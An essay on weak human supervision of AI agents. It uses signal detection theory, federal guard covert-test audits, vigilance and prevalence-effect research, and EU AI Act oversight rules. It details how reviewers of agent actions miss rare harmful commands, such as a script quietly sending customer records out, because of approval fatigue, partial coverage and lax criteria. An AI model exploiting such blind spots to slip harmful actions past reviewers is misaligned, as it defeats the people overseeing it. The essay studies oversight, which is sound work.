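# Weak human supervision of capable AI systems and the problem of detecting threats

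## Supervision as a problem of detecting rare threats

Weak human supervision of an AI system is supervision by people who lack the skill, attention, time or numbers to detect the threats that matter. (Machine-learning researchers also use "weak supervision" to mean training a model on noisy labels, which is a separate subject.) Here, a supervisor is a person who watches a system or checks its work and can report, refuse or stop what it does. A threat is a harmful item, action or defect that the supervisor is there to detect. The problem is older than AI, and researchers have studied it for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. It has returned because companies now give AI systems long tasks and leave people to check the work.

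A guard at the entrance of an office building, such as a United States federal building, works at a fixed post, which is a set place where a guard checks what passes against a list of known threats. The guard has an X-ray screen and the authority to turn people away. Nearly all visitors are harmless, but the post exists to stop the rare one who carries a gun.

A programmer may work with an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. A language model reads the task and writes a command. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which writes the next command, and so on for minutes or hours. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* notes that coding agents review repositories, run commands and work with development tools, which a person previously had to do directly.

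Many of these tools pause at certain points until a person clicks "approve". OpenAI says its agent Codex may pause before leaving the sandbox (the closed-off area in which it works), using the network, or running a command outside a trusted set. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code originally paused by default before running commands or changing files. Automated review has since become the default on several plans. Programmers now do less programming and spend more time supervising the agent. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, starts from this shift.

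### Three ways of being weak

A gun can get past security for different reasons. A guard may look directly at a pistol on the X-ray and not recognize it, because it lies edge-on and nobody taught the guard what that looks like. Another guard may know what pistols look like but be thinking about something else when the bag goes through. A gun may also come in through a side door that has no guard. Someone who counts only the guns that got in can't tell these cases apart and will blame them all on bad guarding.

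The programmer can fail in the same ways. They may read a command carefully and still not see that it copies a file of passwords to an outside server. By the fortieth prompt of the afternoon, they may approve a command without reading it. Anthropic calls this decline in attention after many requests to approve an agent's actions "approval fatigue". A command may also fall inside the trusted set, in which case the tool runs it without showing a prompt.

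These failures need different fixes, so it matters which one has occurred. Training the guard at the main entrance does not stop a weapon from coming in through an unguarded side door, and hiring a guard for that door does little good if the new guard cannot recognise a pistol either. Shorter shifts may help someone whose mind wanders, but they will not teach a tired programmer what an unfamiliar command does.

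### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Four quantities describe a supervisor's situation. The hit rate, H, is the share of threats examined that the supervisor flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless items examined that the supervisor flags. Prevalence is the share of all items that are threats. Coverage is the share of all items that the supervisor examines at all. If the supervisor picks items at random, then

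expected catch = number of items × prevalence × coverage × H.

When a tool selects which items to show, as Codex does with its trusted set, this formula no longer holds exactly, and the result depends on how many of the threats are among those items.

A high hit rate alone is weak evidence of good supervision, since a guard who stops everybody has a hit rate of 1 but is useless. Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas. The theory assumes that every item gives the supervisor some impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions from harmless items form a bell curve, and those from threats form a second, overlapping bell curve further towards "suspicious". The supervisor sets a threshold, called the criterion, and flags whatever falls beyond it. H is the share of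 the threat curve beyond the criterion, and F is the share of the harmless curve beyond it.

Two numbers then summarise the supervisor:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84, and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the supervisor cannot tell threats from harmless items. The criterion, c, is the distance of the line from the midpoint where the curves cross. It is positive when the supervisor needs a good deal of evidence before flagging anything and negative when the supervisor flags readily.

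Having two numbers lets us measure the ability to detect a threat separately from the readiness to report one. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of jury instructions. Different definitions of reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. Radiologists were once disturbed that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, until they learned that part of the disagreement came from how readily each of them called an image abnormal. The remedy was to read every image with a liberal criterion and then reread the positives with a strict one. Factory inspectors are a closer parallel to the guard. They often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes. A manager who saw only the falling hit rate might well send them for retraining they did not need.

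The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as particularly suspect, and simple yes-or-no decisions give no way to test it. There is reason to doubt it for AI agents, because their harmful actions might vary widely in how easy they are to notice. A single d′ would average over a command that deletes a whole disk, which anyone would stop, and a one-character change that weakens a password check, which few would notice.

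Detecting threats also requires deciding what counts as one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who check AI outputs for errors and for unfairness. They point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before judgments about unfairness can be classified as hits or false alarms. A programmer who must decide whether an agent has exceeded its instructions often faces the same difficulty, while a guard with a list of prohibited items seldom does.

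### Ten harmful actions among ten thousand

Suppose an agent, or a group of agents, takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%. The supervisor has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 (d′ ≈ 2.49, c ≈ 0.40), which most people would consider competent.

A supervisor who examines every action would catch an average of 8 of the 10 harmful ones, but would also flag 5% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 500. Only about 1.6% of the roughly 508 flags would therefore be correct. A perfect hit rate with the same false alarm rate would raise that share to just under 2%. For half the flags to be correct at a hit rate of 0.80, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0008, which would require d′ to rise to about 4.

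Next suppose the supervisor is just as skilled and careful as before but has time to review only a fifth of the actions, chosen at random. On average, the sample contains two of the ten harmful actions, and the supervisor catches 1.6. If each harmful action has the same independent chance of being sampled, the supervisor has roughly a one-in-six chance of catching none of the ten.

A change in the criterion can do similar damage and be harder to notice. Suppose the supervisor tires of handling five hundred false alarms, and colleagues may also be complaining about the delays. The supervisor becomes stricter about what to flag, and F drops from 0.05 to 0.01. With d′ still at 2.49, z(H) is now 2.49 − 2.33, or 0.16, and the hit rate falls to about 0.56. The supervisor can still distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones as well as before, but now misses more than four of the ten harmful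 actions.

| Situation | H | F | Coverage | Expected catch | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.80 | 0.05 | 100% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| Random fifth | 0.80 | 0.05 | 20% | 1.6 | about 100 | 1.6% |
| Stricter criterion | 0.56 | 0.01 | 100% | 5.6 | about 100 | 5.3% |
| Attention half the time | 0.40 | 0.025 | 100% | 4 | about 250 | 1.6% |

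The stricter criterion would look like an improvement to an office that tracked only the outcomes of its flags, because false alarms fall by four fifths and a flag is more than three times as likely to be real. The office's records would not show the extra misses, because nobody knows how many threats went through. To measure the hit rate, somebody has to send through a known number of threats without announcing it, which is the purpose of a covert test. People can also drift towards a stricter criterion without deciding to, as in what psychologists call the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

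The bottom row of the table describes a supervisor who examines half the actions properly and approves the other half without looking. This halves both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and d′ falls from 2.49 to about 1.7. By this measure the supervisor has become worse at telling threats from harmless actions, despite knowing as much as before. A low measured d′ is therefore weak evidence of ignorance unless we also know that the supervisor examined the actions.

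Axelsson (1999) applied this arithmetic to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network with a million log records a day and two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of the break-in records at the same false alarm rate, about 58% of its alarms would be real. With a hundred false alarms a day and two real ones, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when an alarm went off. He assumed a single security officer with other duties, and he thought this officer would learn to ignore the alarms even if there were few enough to investigate. The probabilities follow from his assumptions, but his prediction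 about the officer is a guess, and he left the question of how many false alarms an officer would tolerate to future work.

The same caution applies to approval rates for AI agents' actions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts and took this as a sign that manual review can become habitual. The data are Anthropic's own, and it published them to support a change to its product. It also acknowledged that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, in which case even careful reviewers would approve most of them. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show how careful the review is. With the prevalence and d′ of the example, a careful supervisor with a false alarm rate of 0.03 approves about 97% of actions and catches about 73% of the harmful ones. Someone who rejects 3% of prompts at random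 also approves 97%, but catches only 3% of the harmful actions.

### Approval as a training signal

Human approval also shapes the model before the programmer uses it. Developers commonly show people two or more outputs from a model and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model to predict what people will prefer, then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher on that prediction. This lets developers train for qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as the clarity of an explanation.

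The people who compare a model's outputs during training are also supervisors, with their own hit rates and false alarm rates. If they regularly prefer answers with defects they cannot see, training makes such answers more likely. Someone who later reviews the model's outputs may then face the kinds of defects that similar people have already missed.

### From noticing to stopping

Flagging a threat helps only if someone can act on the flag in time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that an effective supervisor needs: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the right intentions. A person who can only watch, or whose stop button does not work, lacks the first. Control over one's own conduct includes staying attentive. The paper's example is someone who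 oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person cannot help losing focus.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the steps. The framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, describes supervision as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, then watches the effect. It treats monitoring as signal detection, which requires that a cue that something is wrong be available to the supervisor, and that the supervisor detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires that the supervisor be able to act and that a workable action exist.

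The programmer's case shows how a chain like this can break. Suppose the agent proposes to run a script that sends customer records to an outside address. If the prompt shows only the script's name, even a skilled and attentive programmer has no cue to notice. If it shows the contents, the programmer may miss the address on line 212 of 300, or see it and mistake it for one of the company's own servers. A programmer who recognizes the threat still needs permission to halt the job and the will to do so with a deadline an hour away. Even then, halting the job is useless if the records have already been sent.

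The two kinds of supervision differ most in timing. A programmer whose tool waits for approval can take as long as needed to think, while a supervisor whose tool runs commands immediately can only read a log of what it has already done. Someone who reads the log an hour later may still find 8 of the 10 harmful actions but can prevent none of them. Gaube and colleagues note more generally that the delay between a cue and the possible failure limits timely intervention, and they accept that real-time supervision may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents. In their scheme, late detection still has some value because developers can use the problems it reveals to redesign or retrain the system.

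Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on a coding agent. In the hiring case, writing down who did what usefully exposed a risk that two designated supervisors would each leave the job to the other. But these exercises only described supervision, and didn't measure how many more errors people catch by following the framework.

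In *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of that 2025 seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output. She adds that monitoring in general may cover every output or only selected samples.

A person can have formal authority over a system but little influence on what it does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, built a mathematical model of how much a person contributes to what a joint human-machine system does. They found that the human share is often low even when the person holds major functions, for example because all of the person's information comes from the machine they supervise. Such a person may be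 legally blamed for a failure they could do almost nothing to prevent. The model assumes stable conditions and a person who knows exactly how reliable both they and the machine are, so its figures are best read as illustrations.

### Five views

People who have thought about weak supervision disagree about how much it can be improved. Some think supervisors fail because organisations train them badly, leave posts empty and seldom test them, so better management would fix a good deal. Others think people are poor at watching for rare events and that training changes this only a little, a view long supported by research on automation. A third group argues that a guard is the wrong model for a supervisor, because guards look for known threats and a capable AI system can cause harm in ways nobody has listed. Inspection theorists think a few supervisors can be effective if they check at random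 and the penalty for being caught is large enough to deter the other side. A fifth view is that AI models should do much of the checking of other AI systems, either to help a human supervisor or to replace one.

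## The case for better training, staffing and testing of supervisors

If supervisors fail mainly because organisations neglect to train, staff and test them, better management should prevent many of these failures. The best evidence comes from the Federal Protective Service (FPS), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that protects about 9,000 federal buildings. About 13,000 guards employed by private contractors screen visitors at roughly 2,500 of these buildings. This is about as favourable a setting for human supervision as any, since the guards stand at fixed posts and can search any bag that looks suspicious.

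### Covert tests at federal buildings

In early 2024, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to carry prohibited items into 14 federal buildings. All 14 housed offices that the public visits, and GAO classed 11 as high-risk. According to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), the investigators put a police baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife in a backpack with ordinary things such as loose clothing, an umbrella and a notepad. Guards found the prohibited item in 14 of the 27 attempts.

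FPS also runs its own covert tests, and its guards did about as badly in those. GAO reviewed 529 records from fiscal years 2020 to 2023 and discarded 41 for reasons such as a written account that did not support the recorded result. Guards missed the item in about half of the remaining 488 tests. The records were too unreliable for GAO to say which items the testers had used, so we cannot tell whether guards miss guns more often than pepper spray.

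Over the same four years, guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items, but nobody knows how many they missed. If visitors' items were as hard to find as the test items, guards missed about as many as they found. The number missed is probably lower, since people who forget they are carrying a pocketknife don't hide it.

### What a covert test measures

A training certificate shows only that a guard once completed a course or passed an exam, while a covert test measures the hit rate at the post during normal work. The covert test's result depends on whether the guard can recognise a baton, whether the machine works, whether the guard is looking at the screen, and whether anyone is at the post.

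Certificates can also be false. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2010) describes a contractor that allegedly told FPS its guards had finished training when it knew they had not. Company officials allegedly gave one guard first-aid and CPR certificates for a $100 bribe. FPS learned of this only because a company employee reported it.

Open inspections miss a lot too. FPS inspectors visit posts to check that guards know their orders and have the right equipment, but a guard can pass these checks and still miss a knife. The Department of Homeland Security has said that inspectors found a deficiency in fewer than 1% of these visits over about four years. During nearly the same period, guards failed half of the covert tests.

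Covert tests measure how often guards catch planted threats, but not how often they raise false alarms. Testers can plant only the threats they have thought of. When a guard misses one, the test doesn't show whether the guard lacked knowledge or attention.

FPS could separate those two causes with tools it already has. Since 2023 its inspectors have run open drills at screening posts, using a dummy pistol, a long knife and an inert pipe bomb. If a guard identifies the pistol in a drill but misses it in a covert test, the problem must be attention, workload or equipment rather than a lack of knowledge. FPS would need to use the same items in both and keep comparable records.

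The guards found 14 of 27 test items, a hit rate of 52%. If the tests were independent and random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 34% to 69%, which is wide but still rules out good screening. Guards with a true hit rate of 80% would find 14 or fewer items in only about one of every thousand sets of 27 tests.

However, GAO chose the buildings itself instead of sampling at random, tested most of them more than once, and calls its sample "nongeneralizable". Its 27 tests show that screening often failed at those 14 buildings, but they can't be used to estimate a national failure rate, rank the contractors or tell which item is hardest to find. The 488 FPS tests make "about half" more believable as a general figure, but how much more depends on where FPS chose to test.

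### Faults that management could fix

If neglect is to blame for the misses, they should have specific causes that can be fixed, and GAO found plenty. In more than 80% of cases, the reason recorded in the FPS database for a guard's failure was "human factor", from which a manager can't work out what to fix. FPS officials agreed that the term was too broad. GAO read the accounts behind these entries and found broken equipment, guards who had botched the closer search that follows a suspicious scan, and guards who had found the item but not notified officials. Testers also recorded similar results as a "pass" in one case and a "fail" in another.

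Because the causes were so vague, the retraining was haphazard. Some guards who missed a fake bomb took a relevant course on detecting explosives, but others took a lesson on screening sensitive areas of the body or repeated the whole screening course. Contractors chose the training and could put a guard into whichever class came next. FPS began reviewing the contractors' plans in August 2023, too late to affect the data GAO examined.

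FPS also had trouble knowing who was at its posts. In 2018 it began rolling out a Post Tracking System to confirm that a qualified guard was at each post in real time. The system failed 782 of 1,487 tasks when FPS assessed it in April 2022, and paper sheets are still the official record. FPS officials said they had since fixed most of the problems but gave GAO no documents to support this. David Marroni (2024), a GAO director, told Congress in *Federal Facility Security* that FPS could not produce some of the training records GAO had requested for guards who missed its items, because FPS could not work out from its system who had been on duty. As a result, nobody could check whether those guards had completed the training they needed.

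Some posts had no guard. Since fiscal year 2022, the Internal Revenue Service has closed 30 taxpayer assistance centres for a full day for lack of guards, and the Social Security Administration counted 510 closures of several hours or a day. Tax officials often learned weeks later that a post had been empty. FPS replied that open posts make up less than 1% of contracted hours, and that better software would not have supplied more guards. Both points are fair, but a low average can hide bad sites, and officials said that more than half of the necessary posts were empty at some tax offices. An office that stays open with a guard missing has less protection against people bringing in weapons, a risk that closing the office avoids.

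FPS was also short of people to check the guards. By July 2024 it had 409 vacancies out of 1,692 authorised positions. The department's inspector general reviewed 258 inspections that had found a deficiency, and in 218 of them the guard did not know the operating procedures. Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says* describes a guard in Pittsburgh who told a visitor to leave a firearm in the bushes before coming back in. FPS skipped the required follow-up in 129 of the 258 cases, or half. The department objected that the inspector general had looked only at the tiny share of visits that went badly. The objection is a good reason not to assume that most guards are like the one in Pittsburgh, but it doesn't explain the missed follow-ups.

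Covert tests are rare too. There were 488 usable tests in four years across about 2,500 guarded buildings, an average of about one per building every twenty years, so a guard could easily go a whole career without one.

### Fifteen years of similar results

GAO had found much the same thing in 2009. Its investigators carried bomb components into ten high-security federal buildings, and nobody stopped them. Two had no guards at the entrance. At three, the guard was not looking at the X-ray screen as some of the components went through. At one, a guard questioned an item and then let it pass. Better training could not have helped at the two unguarded entrances, and could have done little at the three where the guard wasn't looking.

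Even so, training was plainly bad. In one region the Federal Protective Service (FPS) had given none of its roughly 1,500 guards the required X-ray and metal-detector training since 2004, and they were still working without it in January 2010. In 53 tests that FPS ran from July 2009, guards found the gun, knife or fake bomb only 18 times. In one of the tests that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) watched, a guard missed both a gun and a knife on the screen. Only 2 of the 11 guards at that building had received the required training. GAO also looked at seven contractors whose guards had expired certifications, and found that FPS had penalised none of them and had extended all their contracts.

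These results are hard to compare with those from 2024. Guards found the item in 34% of the 53 older tests and about 50% of the 488 later ones. If the tests were alike, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so the guards may have improved. But the later testers may also have used easier items. GAO's own two rounds are even harder to compare, because finding bomb components in a briefcase is a different task from finding a baton in a backpack. The safest conclusion is that guards missed a great deal in both periods.

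Someone who doubts the value of training can point out that FPS has already increased it. After the 2009 findings, FPS raised X-ray and metal-detector training from 8 hours to 16. In 2023 it began requiring contractors to give guards at screening posts two hours of on-the-job training every 60 days. When GAO tested the guards in early 2024, they missed nearly half the items. Trained airport screeners also miss rare items, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one badly run agency.

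Defenders of training can fairly reply that FPS never did what GAO asked. The Washington Times (2014) reported the FPS director's assurance that the agency was working to implement all of GAO's recommendations. GAO's 2025 recommendations were still basic. FPS should record a specific cause for each failure, match retraining to that cause, and analyse the results to improve detection. It should also get proper information about staffing, which required the department to fix or replace the tracking system. The department agreed to all of this, yet GAO still listed every recommendation as open after updates in May 2026. FPS had promised in a memo to document, analyse and track its test data, but did not explain how it would do this or who would be responsible. The results of giving everyone more hours of the same course are weak evidence about whether training aimed at known faults would work.

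Extra hours of general training did not bring these guards to a good standard. Whether training matched to the cause of each failure would do so is unknown, because FPS has not done it consistently. But the argument that the remedy hasn't been properly tried gets weaker with time. FPS spent almost $1.7 billion on contract guards in fiscal year 2024, and auditors have been telling it about these problems since at least 2008. If it still can't apply the remedy, the difficulty of applying it has to count against the remedy. A company that intends to rely on human supervisors should plan for the management they are likely to get, which may be no better than this.

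FPS could test whether the new training works fairly cheaply, by giving it to guards at some randomly chosen buildings and comparing their covert-test results with those at the rest. It would need about 93 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 70%, and it already runs about 120 tests a year. With only 27 tests in each group, it would have about a one in three chance of detecting that rise.

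The House of Representatives voted 402–0 for a bill that would make FPS standardise how it collects and analyses covert-test results (Government Executive, 2025). The bill would also require "cause-specific" training for guards who fail, according to FEDweek's *House passes measures on security space sharing in federal buildings*. Congress has not moved towards a trial with a comparison group, and without one it would still be hard to tell whether the training worked.

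Retraining would also do little for some failures. In tests that GAO published in May 2026, an investigator brought a prohibited weapon into 30 Department of Veterans Affairs medical facilities, and staff detected it at none of them. The department has its own police, and Becker's Hospital Review's *VA security failed all 30 covert weapons tests* reports that two of the facilities had metal detectors. An investigator also drank in plain view from a bottle labelled vodka, and staff did nothing in 25 of 26 tests. Staff do not need training to recognise a bottle of vodka, so either no one was watching or the people who saw it did not think it was their job to act.

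### Competence and training in the EU AI Act

European lawmakers have written much of this view into the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education or migration, and two of its articles deal with the people who supervise those systems.

Article 14 concerns the design of the system and falls mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

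- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

The Act adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt from this rule where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

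The second paragraph of Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*).

The guards show why authority belongs on that list. For its 2010 report, GAO asked more than 50 of them whether they would help an FPS inspector chase a handcuffed person escaping from a building. Some said they would stay at their posts because they feared losing their jobs if they left, a fear that more X-ray training would not have removed.

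None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will assess compliance. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the new dates depend on the class of system.

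| Class of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products under EU product-safety law (Annex I, section A) | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities, which have a grace period | August 2030 |
| Existing components of certain large EU databases and IT systems (Annex X) | 31 December 2030 |

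AI in machinery no longer belongs in the second row. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moved machinery to section B of Annex I, so it falls mainly under the rules of its own sector.

The same amendment weakened a broader duty to train staff. Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, because lawmakers thought the stricter duty was too heavy for smaller firms. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but the change is discouraging for those who blame poor supervision on neglect.

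The larger weakness is that neither Article 14 nor the competence rule in Article 26 requires anyone to test the overseers or specifies what share of threats they must catch. A deployer might therefore try to show compliance with just course certificates. The Act also does not define how much competence is enough, and expertise alone may not make someone good at overseeing a coding agent.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. They also argue that the duty to enable awareness of the bias will be hard to enforce. A firm can easily prove that its staff were taught about automation bias, but it is much harder to prove that they now rely on the machine less.

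A covert test would give better evidence. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants could mix a known number of faulty rankings in with the real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. It would have to pull the planted cases before they affected a real applicant, and should also count how often the reviewers reject sound rankings. A test with only 27 planted cases could reveal that the reviewers were very bad, but would be too small to show with much confidence that they were good.

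## The case that people are poorly suited to watching

Even if every Federal Protective Service post had a trained guard and a working machine, as the agency's auditors asked, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, would still expect the guards to miss many knives. In their view, even competent people do this job poorly because what they are looking for hardly ever appears. Supervisors of automation also face the problem that the machine they watch is nearly always right.

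### The vigilance decrement

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators, whose job looked easy, as Shalev notes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. He built a blank clock face with a six-inch pointer that moved in small, regular steps, and asked volunteers to report the occasional double step. In his 1948 results, people on a two-hour watch missed about ten percentage points more of the double steps after the first half hour than during it. They also took longer to notice the ones they caught. The double steps were as easy to see as before, so it was the watchers' performance that had declined. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

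Mackworth also found that people kept watch better with shorter spells of work, breaks, feedback and, for a while, amphetamines. Later studies by Bergum and Lehr in 1962 and Ross, Russell and Helton in 2014 also found that rest improved vigilance, but breaks don't always help, perhaps because people don't fully rest during them.

The clock is a fair model of someone watching an agent's commands scroll past in a terminal, but a poor model of someone facing a prompt that waits for an answer. A double step is over in an instant, so anyone who glances away misses it. In the vigilance experiments that Judi See and colleagues pooled in 1995, the longest signal lasted a second and a half. An X-ray image or a mammogram, by contrast, stays on the screen until the person moves on, a difference that Jeremy Wolfe stresses in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

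### The prevalence effect

People miss rare things in still pictures too. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping photographs of other objects, on a noisy background that imitated an X-rayed bag. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) took these figures as its starting point. Wolfe's group saw the same pattern in 2007 with realistic images of luggage. People missed 20% of the weapons when half the images contained one, and 46% when one in fifty did.

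Most of this loss comes from a stricter criterion. Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with twenty young adults, who searched for a tool among up to 18 grey photographs of toys, fruit, birds and clothes. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table gives the rates Fleck and Mitroff reported. The values of d′ and c are calculated from those averages with the usual formulas.

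| Prevalence | Missed, no correction key | False alarms, no correction key | d′ | c | Missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

Without the key, people missed three times as many tools at the lowest prevalence as at the highest, yet d′ stayed the same. The match in d′ is partly luck, since the ten people made only about four to seven false alarms in total at each level. But Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) also found, in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, that d′ did not vary with prevalence. The criterion did vary, as did the time people took to decide that a picture contained no target.

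Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity changes both how much evidence people want before they call an object a target and how long they search before giving up. Someone who gives up early may never have looked at the target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports this, reporting that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. Measured d′ can still hold steady, because someone who looks at fewer objects also has fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Similarly, a programmer who stops reading a 300-line script at line 100 will raise fewer false alarms but miss any threat in the remaining 200 lines.

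Fleck and Mitroff had a more hopeful explanation, which was that people saw the tool but were so used to pressing "no" that they pressed it before they could stop themselves. Among people who had a correction key, counting their corrections reduced misses at the lowest prevalence from 27% to 10%, and prevalence no longer had a significant effect. Nearly all the corrections fixed a miss.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009, in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, that the effect persists even with a correction key when people search more complicated images of luggage. The key seems to fix mainly hasty answers. It should therefore help radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, less than airport screeners, who spend three to five seconds on a bag. A programmer clicking through prompts may well be closer to the screener's pace. A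 tool could hold each approved command for a few seconds before running it, which would barely slow the work and would give the programmer time to take back a hasty click.

When targets become rare, people sometimes get stricter about what counts as one and sometimes looser. In 2018 Levari and colleagues had people pick out blue dots among dots ranging from blue to purple. As blue dots became scarce, people started calling purplish ones blue. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the difference to feedback in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% partway through the task. People became stricter about calling a dot blue if they learned after each answer whether they were right, and looser if they did not. In both cases their ability to tell the colors apart, measured by d′, barely changed.

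That result may not carry over to real searches. Lyu and colleagues showed one dot at a time, so nobody could give up a search early, and Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed tools more often when they were rare, even though they got no feedback. Still, supervisors of AI agents get lopsided feedback. A programmer who blocks a harmless command soon finds out because the job stalls, but one who approves a harmful command may never find out. If people learn from the errors they hear about, this should teach them to approve more commands.

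### Making rare threats less rare

An obvious way to help people detect rare threats is to show them threats more often. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together, forcing people to slow down and mixing common targets with rare ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one improved the detection of rare targets. It broke up the long stretches in which targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. The bursts also increased false alarms.

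In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 screeners who had just finished their training and found that they missed rare targets too. A burst of frequent targets with feedback made the screeners more willing to report a target (a more liberal criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stayed roughly constant.

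This can still be worth doing if the supervisor's criterion has drifted. In the earlier example of 10 harmful actions among 10,000, a burst that fully undid the drift would help the supervisor catch 2.4 more of them on average, but would also add about 400 false alarms. That trade is worthwhile if the harmful actions delete customers' records, but not if they leave untidy file names.

People watching simulated camera surveillance also caught a larger share of threats when there were more of them. *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2013) describes an experiment in which Judith Gelernter trained 108 people for half an hour to recognise threats and then had them watch two hours of video of building interiors. The video contained two threats for one group, nine for another and 25 for a third. People missed about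 45% of the threats when there were two, and 25% when there were 25. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

The 45% is a rough figure because 36 people with two threats each had only 72 chances to miss one. All three groups also spent most of their time counting and sorting the hats that people in the videos wore. That task can't explain the difference between the groups, but it probably made everyone worse at spotting threats. A guard who did nothing but watch might do better than any of these groups. The participants were more like a programmer who monitors an agent while writing something else.

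Gelernter suggested routinely showing screeners simulated threats. But people seem to adjust to how often they see each kind of threat, not just to how often they see threats in general. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had already mixed common and rare targets in 2005, so that about half of the pictures contained something to find. People missed 11% of the common targets but 52% of those that appeared in one picture in a hundred.

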